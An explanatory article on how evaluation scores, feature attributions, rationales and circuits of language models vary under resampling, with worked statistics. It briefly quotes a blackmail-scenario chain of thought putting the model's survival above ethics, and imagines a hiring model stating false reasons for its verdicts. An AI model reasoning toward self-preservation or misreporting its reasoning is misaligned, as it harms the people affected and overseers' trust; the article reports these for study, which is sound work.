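# How stable explanations and safety scores of language models are when the model is sampled again

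## What varies when a model is sampled again

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Software uses those probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again, repeating these steps to build an answer. The picking usually involves chance, so a user who asks the same question twice can get two different answers. The model's stated reasons may also differ, and so may its score on a safety test.

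Developers, outside testers and regulators use explanations and test scores to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. If a model refuses a dangerous request once, it may usually refuse such requests, or it may have refused by chance. Sampling the model again helps distinguish the two. Averaging over repeated samples reduces the noise, but not the variation that comes from real differences between questions, wordings or models.

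### From probabilities to one answer

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), illustrates sampling with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, which gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software then draws a word at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The network computes the next probabilities from this longer text, so one early draw can change everything that follows.

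The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. The model therefore defines a probability for every possible answer to a given prompt. These probabilities form the model's output distribution, and one complete answer sampled from it is called a rollout.

Computers sample from a language model using a pseudorandom number generator, a procedure whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting number, the seed. The same model, prompt, settings and seed produce the same draws, while a new seed gives a new rollout. The choice of seed is arbitrary, so a finding that holds for only one seed is about a single draw. Fixing the seed makes an experiment repeatable, but Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the practice brittle because it works only for exactly the same model.

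Temperature does something else: it changes the probabilities. The software divides every logit *u* by the temperature τ before applying the softmax, so that the probability of token *i* becomes

p_i = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ).

At a temperature (τ) of 1, the word "all" keeps its probability of 0.44. That probability rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. At a temperature of 10, the four words have almost equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. In principle the output then never changes, but in practice some variation remains.

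A steady output at temperature zero is easy to misread because greedy decoding hides the model's uncertainty without removing it (Messing, 2026, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*). A token with probability 0.44 is chosen every time if every other token is less likely, just as a token with probability 0.99 would be. If the first token determines whether a model refuses or helps with a crime, and refusal has a 90% probability there, a tester at temperature zero sees only refusals, while one in ten users at temperature 1 gets help.

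### Attributions, rationales and scores

Repeated sampling can disturb three kinds of result that matter for safety.

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. If a model labels the film review "dull plot, superb acting" as positive, an attribution might give "superb" +0.6, "dull" −0.3 and the other words roughly zero. Researchers similarly look inside the network for a circuit, a small subset of its connections that produces a given behaviour.

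A rationale is text in which the model gives reasons, either before its answer (a chain of thought) or after it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses a fictional scenario in which a model can resort to blackmail. One chain of thought there includes the sentence "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." This sentence comes from a single rollout, and the same prompt leads to many chains of thought, some of which may never mention survival, so the sentence alone may not reveal the model's motive.

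An evaluation score summarizes many answers in one number. For example, if a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests and a judge (a person or another model) marks 10 answers as harmful, the harmful-answer rate is 10%.

### Where the variation comes in

Between the training of a model and a published result, chance or somebody's choice enters at six points.

1. The training seed. Training typically starts from random numbers and goes through the data in random order, so two runs of the same recipe produce two different networks.
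2. The test questions. Whoever assembled the 100 harmful requests could have assembled another 100, equally suitable, and some sets are easier to refuse than others.
3. The prompt wording. The same request can be blunt or polite, and it can come with different instructions around it.
4. The sampled output, which depends on the seed and the temperature.
5. The explanation method's own sampling. LIME, a widely used attribution method, makes random changes to the input, records how the output responds and fits a simple formula to the results. Other random changes give somewhat different attributions, even though the model and its answer have stayed the same. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, list this sensitivity among LIME's weaknesses.
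6. The judge. Two judges can disagree about whether a half-hearted refusal counts as harmful, and a judge that is itself a language model may disagree with its own earlier verdict.

Resampling means drawing again from one of these sources while holding the others fixed. The stability of a result is how little it changes under a stated kind of resampling. A claim that a score is stable needs to name the source that was resampled, because a score that barely changes from one output seed to the next may change a lot when somebody rewords the prompt.

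### A model that complies one time in ten

Suppose a model complies with a particular harmful request 10% of the time, given a fixed wording, a fixed temperature and a judge who makes no mistakes. That 10% is the estimand, the quantity the tester wants to know. The wording, temperature and judging rule are part of its definition, so changing any of them creates a new estimand, which may have a different value.

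The tester can only estimate the 10% compliance rate from the share of sampled answers that comply. With one answer, this share is 0% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. With ten answers, the tester sees no compliance about 35% of the time, exactly one compliant answer 39% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. With 100 answers, the number that comply nearly always falls between 4 and 16.

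The standard error measures this scatter as the typical distance between an estimate and its average over many repetitions of the study. For a rate *p* and *n* independent samples, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n). When *p* is 10% or 90%, that is 30 percentage points for one sample, 9.5 for ten and 3 for a hundred. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this interval for evaluations with many questions. A tester who sees 10 compliant answers in 100 would report an interval of 4.1% to 15.9%. The 95% describes the procedure rather than any single interval, which either contains the true value or doesn't. According to *What are confidence intervals?*, a page in the statistics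 handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, if many people repeated the sampling and each computed an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value. Actual coverage can differ greatly from the advertised figure. The tester does not know *p* and has to put the observed share into the formula, so when the observed share is 0%, the standard error is also zero. The interval then shrinks to a single point, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, and makes it look certain that the model never complies.

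| Samples | Chance of seeing no compliance | True standard error | Actual coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30 points | 0% |
| 10 | 35% | 9.5 points | 65% |
| 100 | about 1 in 38,000 | 3 points | 93% |

Even at 100 samples, coverage is uneven. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates coverage of 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% but only 91.1% at 10.7%. Because counts are whole numbers, a tiny change in the true rate can put it outside the interval computed from a fairly common count. For a safety claim, the row with ten samples is the alarming one, because a third of testers would see no failures and compute an interval of zero width around the wrong rate.

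### Noise that shrinks and differences that stay

So far there has been only one request. Real tests use many, and then a score of 10% can describe quite different models.

Suppose a tester picks ten requests at random from a large pool of harmful requests and puts each one to two models once. Model A has a 10% chance of complying each time it is given any request in the pool. Model B always complies with a tenth of the requests in the pool and always refuses the rest. Both models have an expected score of 10% with a standard error of 9.5 points, but their scores vary for different reasons. Model A's score varies because of prediction noise, Wang's term for the variation that arises because a model answers the same question differently each time. Model B's score varies because of data noise, since another ten requests might have included none of the ones it complies with, or three.

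Miller gives the formula that separates the two. Let *x* be the model's average score on a question, σ² the variance of its answers to that question, *n* the number of questions and *K* the number of answers per question. Then

variance of the overall score = (variance of *x* across questions + average σ² / K) / n.

Only the σ² term shrinks as *K* grows. If the tester collects 100 answers to each request, the standard error for Model A falls from 9.5 points to just under 1. For Model B it stays at 9.5, since the extra answers only repeat the first ones. Most tests will fall between these two cases. In Miller's worked example, each answer is scored right or wrong, and the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. A second answer per question then cuts the variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

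Answers to the same request are not independent evidence about other requests. If a tester collects 100 answers to each of ten requests and puts *n* = 1,000 into the simple formula, the standard error for Model B will be ten times too small. Miller advises averaging the answers to each request first, then computing the standard error across those averages.

Whether Model B's 9.5 points count as uncertainty depends on what is being estimated. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of the institute's report on AI testing, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Running Model B once on the ten requests is enough to measure its performance on them. But ten requests give a very imprecise estimate of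 its performance on the whole pool, and only adding more requests will improve it. Safety claims are nearly always about the pool, because users also send requests that aren't in the test set.

Model B grants one request and refuses the other nine. This difference is also a property of the model, and probably the one a safety team would most like to know about, but an average of 10% hides it. Success rates can also differ between wordings of the same request. If a request succeeds 2% of the time when phrased bluntly and 18% when framed as fiction, more samples will make both estimates more precise but won't remove the difference between them. More samples also won't remove differences between judges with different standards or between networks trained from different seeds. The tester has to choose whether to average over such differences or report them separately, and state that choice.

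### Stable explanations that are wrong

An explanation can be perfectly stable across samples and still contain nothing true, and no formula for the standard error can detect this.

An attribution method can ignore the model and give each of the *P* parts of the input the same score, 1/P. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses this method as an example of stability that is trivial to achieve, because no new seed or training run can change the result. The method would also get the maximum score of 1 on the reliability index of Sengupta and colleagues. The index equals 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between an explanation and the explanation after a small, harmless change, so Δ is zero for a constant explanation. Sengupta and colleagues do not offer the index as a replacement for checks of faithfulness. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) also warns that a method designed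 only to minimise sensitivity ends up constant and trivial.

Rationales can fail in this way too, and less visibly. For example, a model that screens job applications might end every verdict with "I considered only the candidate's experience" even though the candidate's name sways its decision. Over a thousand rollouts, it would repeat the same false sentence every time.

The sentence lacks faithfulness, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Repetition probably makes the problem worse, because people tend to believe an account that never changes.

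Instability is better evidence about whether an explanation is faithful than stability is, but it can be misread. If an attribution method scores the same word +0.6 on one run and −0.2 on the next, while the model, input and output are unchanged, at least one score is unfaithful, because they can't both be right about the same quantity. With rationales from separate rollouts, however, the model may have reached its answer by a different route each time, in which case faithful rationales should differ.

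## Feature attributions across runs and training seeds

Attributions can change from run to run because the most widely used methods estimate their scores from a random sample of altered inputs. A larger sample makes the estimates more stable, but two networks trained from different seeds can still have different attributions even when they are equally accurate. For models that write text, attributions also depend on whether they explain one particular answer or the whole range of answers the model might have given. A word can score zero for the particular answer and still have a large effect on that range.

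### How LIME and SHAP compute a score

LIME explains one prediction at a time. Given the film review "dull plot, superb acting", it makes many copies of the text and deletes random words from each, leaving, say, "plot, superb" or "dull acting". The model estimates the probability that each copy is positive. LIME then fits a linear formula that predicts these probabilities from the words present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each word's coefficient is its attribution. Because the deletions are random, the attributions can differ between runs.

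SHAP estimates Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are the *d* features of the input. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. So the formula amounts to adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that *i* makes when its turn comes.

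Suppose a model reading the phrase "not bad" gives a positive review a probability of 0.5 with neither word, 0.4 with "not" alone, 0.1 with "bad" alone and 0.8 with both. Adding "not" first changes the probability by −0.1, and adding it after "bad" changes it by +0.7. The Shapley value of "not" is the average of these changes, 0.3. For "bad", the changes are −0.4 and +0.4, which average to zero. The two values add up to 0.3, the full rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

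Two words have four sets, but twenty words have more than a million, so SHAP software usually uses only a random sample of them. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies another source of randomness, the treatment of absent features. A credit model with savings as an input cannot run without a savings figure, so SHAP fills in figures from other applicants, the background data, and averages the resulting outputs. A new random draw of background applicants gives new scores.

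The software can treat savings as absent by borrowing figures from any applicant, or only from applicants who resemble this one in the features still present. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that these two rules agree only when the features are independent. Otherwise the rules define different Shapley values, and more sampling will bring each estimate closer to its own Shapley value.

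### How fast the error shrinks

Suppose the software draws *m* random orders and records the change that one feature makes in each. Each change has the Shapley value φ as its mean and some variance σ². Because the orders are independent, the variances add, so the sum of the changes has variance mσ². The estimate is this sum divided by *m*, so its variance is mσ²/m² = σ²/m and its standard error is σ/√m.

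In the "not bad" example, the changes for "not" are −0.1 and +0.7, which lie 0.4 on either side of their average, so σ is 0.4. Now imagine a longer review in which two words have true Shapley values of 0.30 and 0.25, both with this σ, and software that draws separate orders for each word. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of √2 × 0.4/√m. Treating the errors as normally distributed gives the chance that the words swap rank:

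| Random orders per word | Standard error of each score | One run ranks the words wrongly | Two runs disagree on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | 33% | 44% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 19% | 31% |
| 400 | 0.02 | 4% | 7% |
| 1,600 | 0.01 | 0.02% | 0.04% |

Although a standard error of 0.04 is small compared with a score of 0.30, nearly a third of all pairs of runs with 100 orders would differ in which word ranks as more important.

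LIME's error shrinks at about the same rate in practice. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, explained each input ten times and measured the average distance between the explanations. On news texts, this distance for LIME fell from 0.047 with 25 altered copies to 0.022 with 100, slightly more than the halving expected if error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies.

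KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that fits a regression to the sampled sets, did much worse on the same texts. Its distances ran from about 65,000 to over six million at settings of up to 100 samples, then dropped to 1.7 at 150. The distances were probably so large because a regression with almost as many unknowns as data points has no stable solution. The texts averaged 43 words, and on tables with 30 and 34 columns the problem also stopped once the samples clearly outnumbered the columns. Captum, the library Müller and colleagues used, defaults to 25 samples for KernelSHAP and 50 for LIME, which they found too few for many of their networks. Longer texts make the problem worse, as *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) also notes, because reliable Shapley estimates then need more samples.

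Some attribution methods, such as Integrated Gradients, use no random numbers. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of the model's output along a straight path from a blank input to the real one. Rerunning it on the same network with the same settings should give the same scores, though retraining the network can still change them.

### Measures of stability for a ranking

People mostly read attributions as a ranked list, so the usual measures compare rankings. Top-*k* overlap takes the *k* highest-scoring features from each run and computes their Jaccard index. If one run's top three are "superb", "dull" and "plot" and another's are "superb", "dull" and "acting", the runs share two of four words and the index is 0.5. Rank correlation uses the whole list. Spearman's version is

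ρ = 1 − 6 Σ D² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of features and *D* is the difference between a feature's ranks in the two runs. A value of 1 means identical rankings. With five features, swapping the top two gives 0.9, and so does swapping the bottom two, although a reader would care far more about the top. Top-three overlap misses both swaps.

Whether an explanation looks stable can depend on the measure. Hwang and colleagues trained models on four tables of personal data and ran SHAP five times per person, each time with a new random draw of 100 background rows. They compared the disagreement between runs with a benchmark from randomly shuffled scores or rankings. For one neural network on a credit dataset of 45,000 people, practically no pair of runs exceeded the benchmark when they measured the plain distance between scores, but 49% did when they measured the overlap between the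 top three features. The most important feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. A rejected loan applicant could therefore get a different main reason each time because of score changes too small to exceed the distance benchmark. On two datasets of under 1,000 people, the most important feature stayed the same about 96% of the time. Explanations could be unstable even when the model was highly confident in its prediction.

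Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a measure of how far down the list a user can trust the order. They run the method 50 times on one input, smooth each feature's 50 scores into a curve, and rank the features by average score. The distance between two curves *p* and *q* is

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q).

The distance between two curves extends the Jaccard index. It is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is *k*-stable if *k* is the largest number for which every pair among the top *k* features is at least a threshold distance apart. Conti and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9.

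For two bell curves of equal width, their formula gives a distance of 0.9 when the means are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. The words with true values of 0.30 and 0.25 would have a distance of 0.64 with 100 random orders and 0.88 with 400, and would reach 0.9 at about 460. Even then, a single run would reverse them around 3% of the time. The measure describes single runs, so a low *k* need not be permanent. Averaging 50 runs makes the standard error about seven times smaller and can establish an order that no single run could.

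Conti and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and DiCE with a baseline of random scores on four tabular datasets, covering diabetes, heart disease, mobile phones and customers leaving a company. DiCE looks for changes to the input that would flip the prediction, and scores features accordingly. The researchers ran each method 50 times on each of 50 cases per dataset. The table gives their results for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Ties count for both sides.

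| Share of cases | Churn | Diabetes | Heart | Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP's *k* at least as high as LIME's | 100% | 100% | 74% | 96% |
| LIME's *k* at least as high as SHAP's | 0% | 0% | 36% | 16% |
| LIME's *k* at least as high as DiCE's | 98% | 96% | 88% | 100% |
| Random scores' *k* at least as high as DiCE's | 96% | 34% | 64% | 82% |

SHAP was the most stable method, and DiCE often did no better than random scores. The methods ranked similarly for three other kinds of model. On the churn and diabetes data, SHAP's scores were practically identical in all 50 runs.

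This result seems to contradict Hwang and colleagues' finding, probably because the two teams resampled different things. Hwang and colleagues redrew the background data each time. Conti and colleagues gave SHAP and LIME the same background data, and SHAP's near-identical scores suggest that this data also stayed the same from run to run. If so, only the sampling of feature sets could vary, which causes little variation when there are few features and many samples. SHAP can therefore be stable when the background data is fixed but unstable when it is redrawn.

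Fixing or compressing the background does not solve the problem either. When Hwang and colleagues summarized the background by clustering similar rows, the runs agreed much better, but the clustering also changed the quantity being estimated. For a decision tree on the credit data, 89% of the resulting explanations differed from the full-background explanation by more than the top-three benchmark, compared with 6% with random rows. Conti and colleagues add that *k*-stability can reach its maximum even for made-up scores, as long as every feature gets a different score and keeps it.

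They leave text to future work, and their results provide little evidence about language models. The tables have a modest number of columns, while a prompt can have thousands of tokens. In their simulations, *k*-stability fell as they packed more features into the same range of scores. They also assume that features act independently near the input being explained, which is false for a phrase like "not bad", where "not" changes the effect of "bad". Unlike a classifier, a language model that samples may also give different outputs for the same input.

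### Networks trained from different seeds

Even a perfectly estimated attribution describes only one trained network. For *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained small text classifiers ten times each, changing only the seed. The accuracy of one type of network varied by about 1.5 percentage points on average, yet 40 to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds. They measured importance mainly with attention weights, which show how strongly the network draws on each word. These weights are doubtful explanations because quite different weights can produce nearly the same prediction, but they saw similar patterns with gradients and LIME.

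Müller and colleagues isolated the effect of the seed more strictly. They trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on news texts. All networks for a dataset saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random initialization. They kept only networks with accuracy within 5% of the best and compared explanations only where two networks predicted the same label. The networks' output probabilities were nearly indistinguishable, but their attributions varied widely, especially when measured by top-*k* overlap.

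Some of that variation could still be sampling noise. Müller and colleagues used 300 samples for LIME and KernelSHAP in this comparison. On the news texts, two runs on the same network then differed by 0.012 on average for LIME but by 0.95 for KernelSHAP. LIME's differences between networks are therefore easier to interpret than KernelSHAP's. In general, with *m* independent samples per explanation,

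variance across networks = variance of the exact scores + average σ² / m.

As with Miller's formula for test scores, more samples shrink only the last term. The first term belongs to the networks.

Researchers disagree about what a large first term means. Madhyastha and Jain think the factors behind a decision should stay roughly the same across seeds. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) likewise assumes that accurate models fine-tuned from the same starting network use comparable features, so a reliable method should highlight the same ones. On this view, disagreement between seeds counts against the training or the attribution method. Müller and colleagues instead take such disagreement as evidence that the networks solve the task in different ways, which they call the Rashomon effect. If they are right, a faithful method must give different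 attributions for these networks.

When attributions differ between two equally accurate networks trained from different seeds, the safer default is to assume that the networks rely on different words, because equal accuracy doesn't show that they rely on the same ones. The attribution method also matters, since *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) finds that some methods are more consistent across model seeds than others. A fair test would first measure how much the attributions vary across repeated runs on each network, then check whether deleting the highlighted words changes that network's output more than deleting other words.

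Hwang and colleagues ran something close to the first half of this test by varying the training seed and the explanation seed separately. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on the two small datasets, but less on the two datasets of about 45,000 people. Small datasets probably allow training to reach a wider range of solutions.

Feature attributions from models trained with other seeds matter when a developer claims that a training recipe removes reliance on, say, an applicant's name, because one network is only one sample of what the recipe can produce. They also matter when a developer replaces a model, since an explanation of the old network may be wrong for a new one with the same accuracy. They are not relevant to a safety claim about one released model.

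### One answer or the whole distribution

A language model makes a separate prediction for every token, so it doesn't have a single output to explain as a classifier does. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that an attribution has no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies five things: the number to explain (such as a token's log-probability), what stays fixed, which output is the target, how the model generates text, and which parts of the input may receive credit.

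Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely, but if only the prompt can receive credit, it goes to "black". Nguyen measured this effect with Integrated Gradients on 120 short factual questions. The model's own earlier output received 29% of the credit, and the question received 25%. Restricting credit to the prompt changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens, which had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the original ranking. Explaining a token's log-probability instead of its logit gave a correlation of 0.57. These differences are not sampling noise, because Integrated Gradients is deterministic and Nguyen used greedy decoding.

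Once the model samples its answers, the analyst also has to choose between one answer and the distribution. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define a score for one answer. For a response *r*, a prompt *p* and a prompt token *t*, it is

A_t = log [ P(r | p) / P(r | p with t unknown) ].

The denominator averages the probability of the same response over every token that could replace *t*, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt. The method feeds the original response to the model and records the probabilities the model assigns to it, so scoring requires no new sampling. But the original response may itself be only one of many the model could have sampled. When Shilpika and colleagues used sampled responses, they ran each prompt 500 times and explained the most frequent response.

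Such a score can miss what a safety team needs to know. Suppose adding the phrase "in a story" to a dangerous request has this effect:

| Model's answer | With the phrase | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 60% | 60% |
| Helps | 30% | 5% |
| Asks what the user means | 10% | 35% |

If the tester samples a refusal and asks how much the phrase contributed to it, a log-ratio of this kind gives log(0.6/0.6), which is zero, even though the phrase has made help six times as likely. Both results are correct because they measure the phrase's effect on different answers. To explain the distribution, the tester has to compare all the answers, for example with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), where *P* and *Q* are the probabilities with and without the phrase. The divergence here is 0.41, and zero would mean no effect. If the concern is misuse, the change in the rate of help, 25 percentage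 points, is a more direct measure.

Some methods capture part of the distribution. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) mask one input token at a time and compute this divergence for the next token the model would write. That covers every possible next token but only one position in the answer. They combine the divergence with two other quantities, one estimated with random vectors, so the method has some sampling noise of its own. They report that their scores change less than those of earlier methods when the decoding settings change or the input is rephrased. Stability across decoding settings is hard to interpret, however, because a new temperature can lead the model to write a different text, and the explanation should then change.

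*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) applies Shapley values to whole sampled answers. It removes parts of the prompt, lets the model answer, and turns each answer into a number, the payoff. Exact Shapley values add up to the difference between the payoffs of the full prompt and the empty one, because the payoff of every prompt in between is added once and subtracted once. If the model answers the same shortened prompt twice and the payoffs differ, they no longer cancel. In the "not bad" example, a payoff for "not" of 0.4 one time and 0.6 the other would make the total wrong by 0.1.

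Storing the first answer to each shortened prompt and reusing it makes the scores add up again and saves computation. With ten features, the model answers 1,024 prompts instead of 10,240. But each stored answer is still a single sample, and Naudot and colleagues warn that reusing it can make the model look less random than it is. Averaging several answers per prompt brings the scores closer to each feature's effect on the expected payoff, which is a property of the model's answer distribution. In their own experiment, with one OpenAI model at a temperature of 0.2, they defined the payoff as similarity to the model's answer to the full prompt, so the scores depend on which answer the model happened to give first.

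Sampled answers also make attribution more expensive. Let s² be the variance of the payoff between answers to the same shortened prompt. Each change in the Shapley average is a difference between two payoffs, so it picks up an extra variance of 2s², or 2s²/K if the analyst averages *K* answers per prompt. With *m* random orders and new answers each time,

variance of the estimate = (σ² + 2s² / K) / m.

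Suppose the payoff is 1 if the model complies and 0 if it refuses, and it complies about half the time, so that s² is 0.25. With σ at 0.4, 100 orders and one answer per prompt, the standard error is 0.08, compared with 0.04 if the model's answers did not vary between samples. Reducing it to 0.04 takes about 410 orders. Collecting four answers per prompt for the original 100 orders takes nearly as many model calls but reduces it only to 0.053, so drawing new orders is a better use of a fixed number of calls than repeating prompts.

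## Circuits inside a model across datasets and wordings

Feature attributions show which words mattered, and circuits show which connections inside the network carried their effect. Circuits also vary, depending on the example prompts, their wording and the settings of the search. Sampling doesn't cause this variation, because the usual methods use the model's next-token probabilities directly and never draw a token. Better scoring removes some of the variation, but some remains because the models studied so far use different connections for different wordings of the same task.

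### How researchers find a circuit

Most language models today are transformers, whose layers contain two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks process the information at each position. Components pass their output to components in later layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 such connections.

A model given the text "Then, Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to" should continue with "Anna". Researchers pair this clean input with a corrupted one, in which Carl gives the book and nothing favours Anna over Ben. They run the model on both inputs and record the value of every connection. Then they run the clean input again, but replace one connection's value with its value from the corrupted run, which they call patching. If the logit of "Anna" exceeds that of "Ben" by 3.0 before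 patching and by 2.2 after, the connection's importance is the change, −0.8.

In symbols, the importance of connection *e* for a clean input *x* and a corrupted input *x′* is

S(e) = Y(x, M_e(x′)) − Y(x, M_e(x)),

where M_e is the value the connection carries and Y is the output measure, in this case the difference between the two logits. Researchers average S over many pairs of inputs and keep the connections whose averages are furthest from zero. The estimand is therefore an average over a whole population of prompts, and the dataset is only a sample from it.

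In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) computed the exact score of every connection in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of a connection's score across inputs was often about half its mean. This spread is real, since a connection can matter more for one sentence than for another, but it makes an average over few inputs imprecise.

### Why the fast methods are approximate

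By Méloux and colleagues' count, exact patching takes two model runs per connection for each input, or about 65 million runs for GPT-2 small on 1,000 inputs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores all connections at once, with two forward runs and one backward run per input. It multiplies the difference between a connection's clean and corrupted values by the slope of the output with respect to the connection's value. The result is exact only if the output changes linearly with that value. EAP-IG, a refinement based on Integrated Gradients, averages the slope over many steps between the corrupted and the clean input.

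Even the average slope can put connections in the wrong order, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, show with a small example. Two connections add their effects to one output while the input moves from 0 to 3. The first connection behaves like this:

| Input moves | Change in the connection's value | Slope of the output | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
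| from 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| from 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| from 2 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The first connection's true effect is 2/3. EAP multiplies the whole change, 5/3, by the slope at one end and gets 5/3. EAP-IG multiplies the same change by the average slope of 2/3 and gets 10/9. The second connection has a constant slope and a true effect of 1, which both methods get right. Both therefore rank the first connection above the second, although the first has the smaller effect. They overestimate the first connection because most of its change happens where the output does not respond to it.

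In GPT-2 small, EAP's scores also varied more from input to input than the exact scores did, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean. This variation can put connections on the wrong side of the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit. Suppose two connections on either side of the cut-off have average effects 5% apart, with independent, normally distributed errors. With 100 inputs, their scores would be in the wrong order 24% of the time if the standard deviation were half the mean, and 36% of the time if it equaled the mean. With 1,000 inputs, the rates would be about 1% and 13%.

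### New data and new settings

Méloux and colleagues then measured how much whole circuits change. They applied EAP-IG to GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a Meta model with about a billion parameters) and the version of Llama-3.2-1B that Meta trained to follow instructions. Besides the task with the names, they used subject-verb agreement ("The books on the table" calls for a plural verb) and completing a year so that it is later than one already given.

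For each combination they built 100 bootstrap datasets, each the same size as the original and drawn from it at random with replacement, so some examples appear several times and about 37% are missing. In other runs they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index of their connections and measured the circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. Each cell below gives the average Jaccard index, then the circuit error.

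| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.67 / 0.11 | 0.88 / 0.03 | 0.89 / 0.01 |
| Names, Llama | 0.39 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.15 | 0.88 / 0.16 |
| Names, Llama Instruct | 0.34 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.22 | 0.74 / 0.18 |
| Years, Llama | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.24 | 0.64 / 0.22 |
| Years, Llama Instruct | 0.33 / 0.21 | 0.51 / 0.18 | 0.85 / 0.17 |
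| Verbs, GPT-2 small | 1.00 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.06 | not run |
| Verbs, Llama | 0.66 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.77 | not run |
| Verbs, Llama Instruct | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.74 | not run |
| Average | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.79 / 0.30 | 0.80 / 0.15 |

An index of 0.56 means that two circuits of 25 connections share about 18. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Only the verb circuit in GPT-2 small passes, and it consists of a single connection. (The same bootstrap datasets can also give each connection's score a confidence interval.)

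The average circuit error is about half as large with paraphrasing as with new datasets, mostly because the paraphrasing average leaves out the verb task. On the five combinations of model and task that have all three results, the average error is 0.38 for bootstrap datasets, 0.16 for new datasets and 0.15 for paraphrasing. The gap between bootstrap and new datasets is odd, because in theory a bootstrap dataset should change an average about as much as a new dataset of the same size. For the names task in Llama, the error was 0.66 with bootstrap datasets and 0.15 with new ones, so the datasets probably differed in more than random sampling. Llama's verb circuit disagreed with the model on 80% of inputs, so it explains little even if it is stable.

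Changing the settings had larger effects. For the year task in Llama Instruct, Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and type of patching. Two of the resulting circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared three, an index of 0.086. Their circuit errors were 0.20 and 0.19, so circuit error is almost no help in choosing between them.

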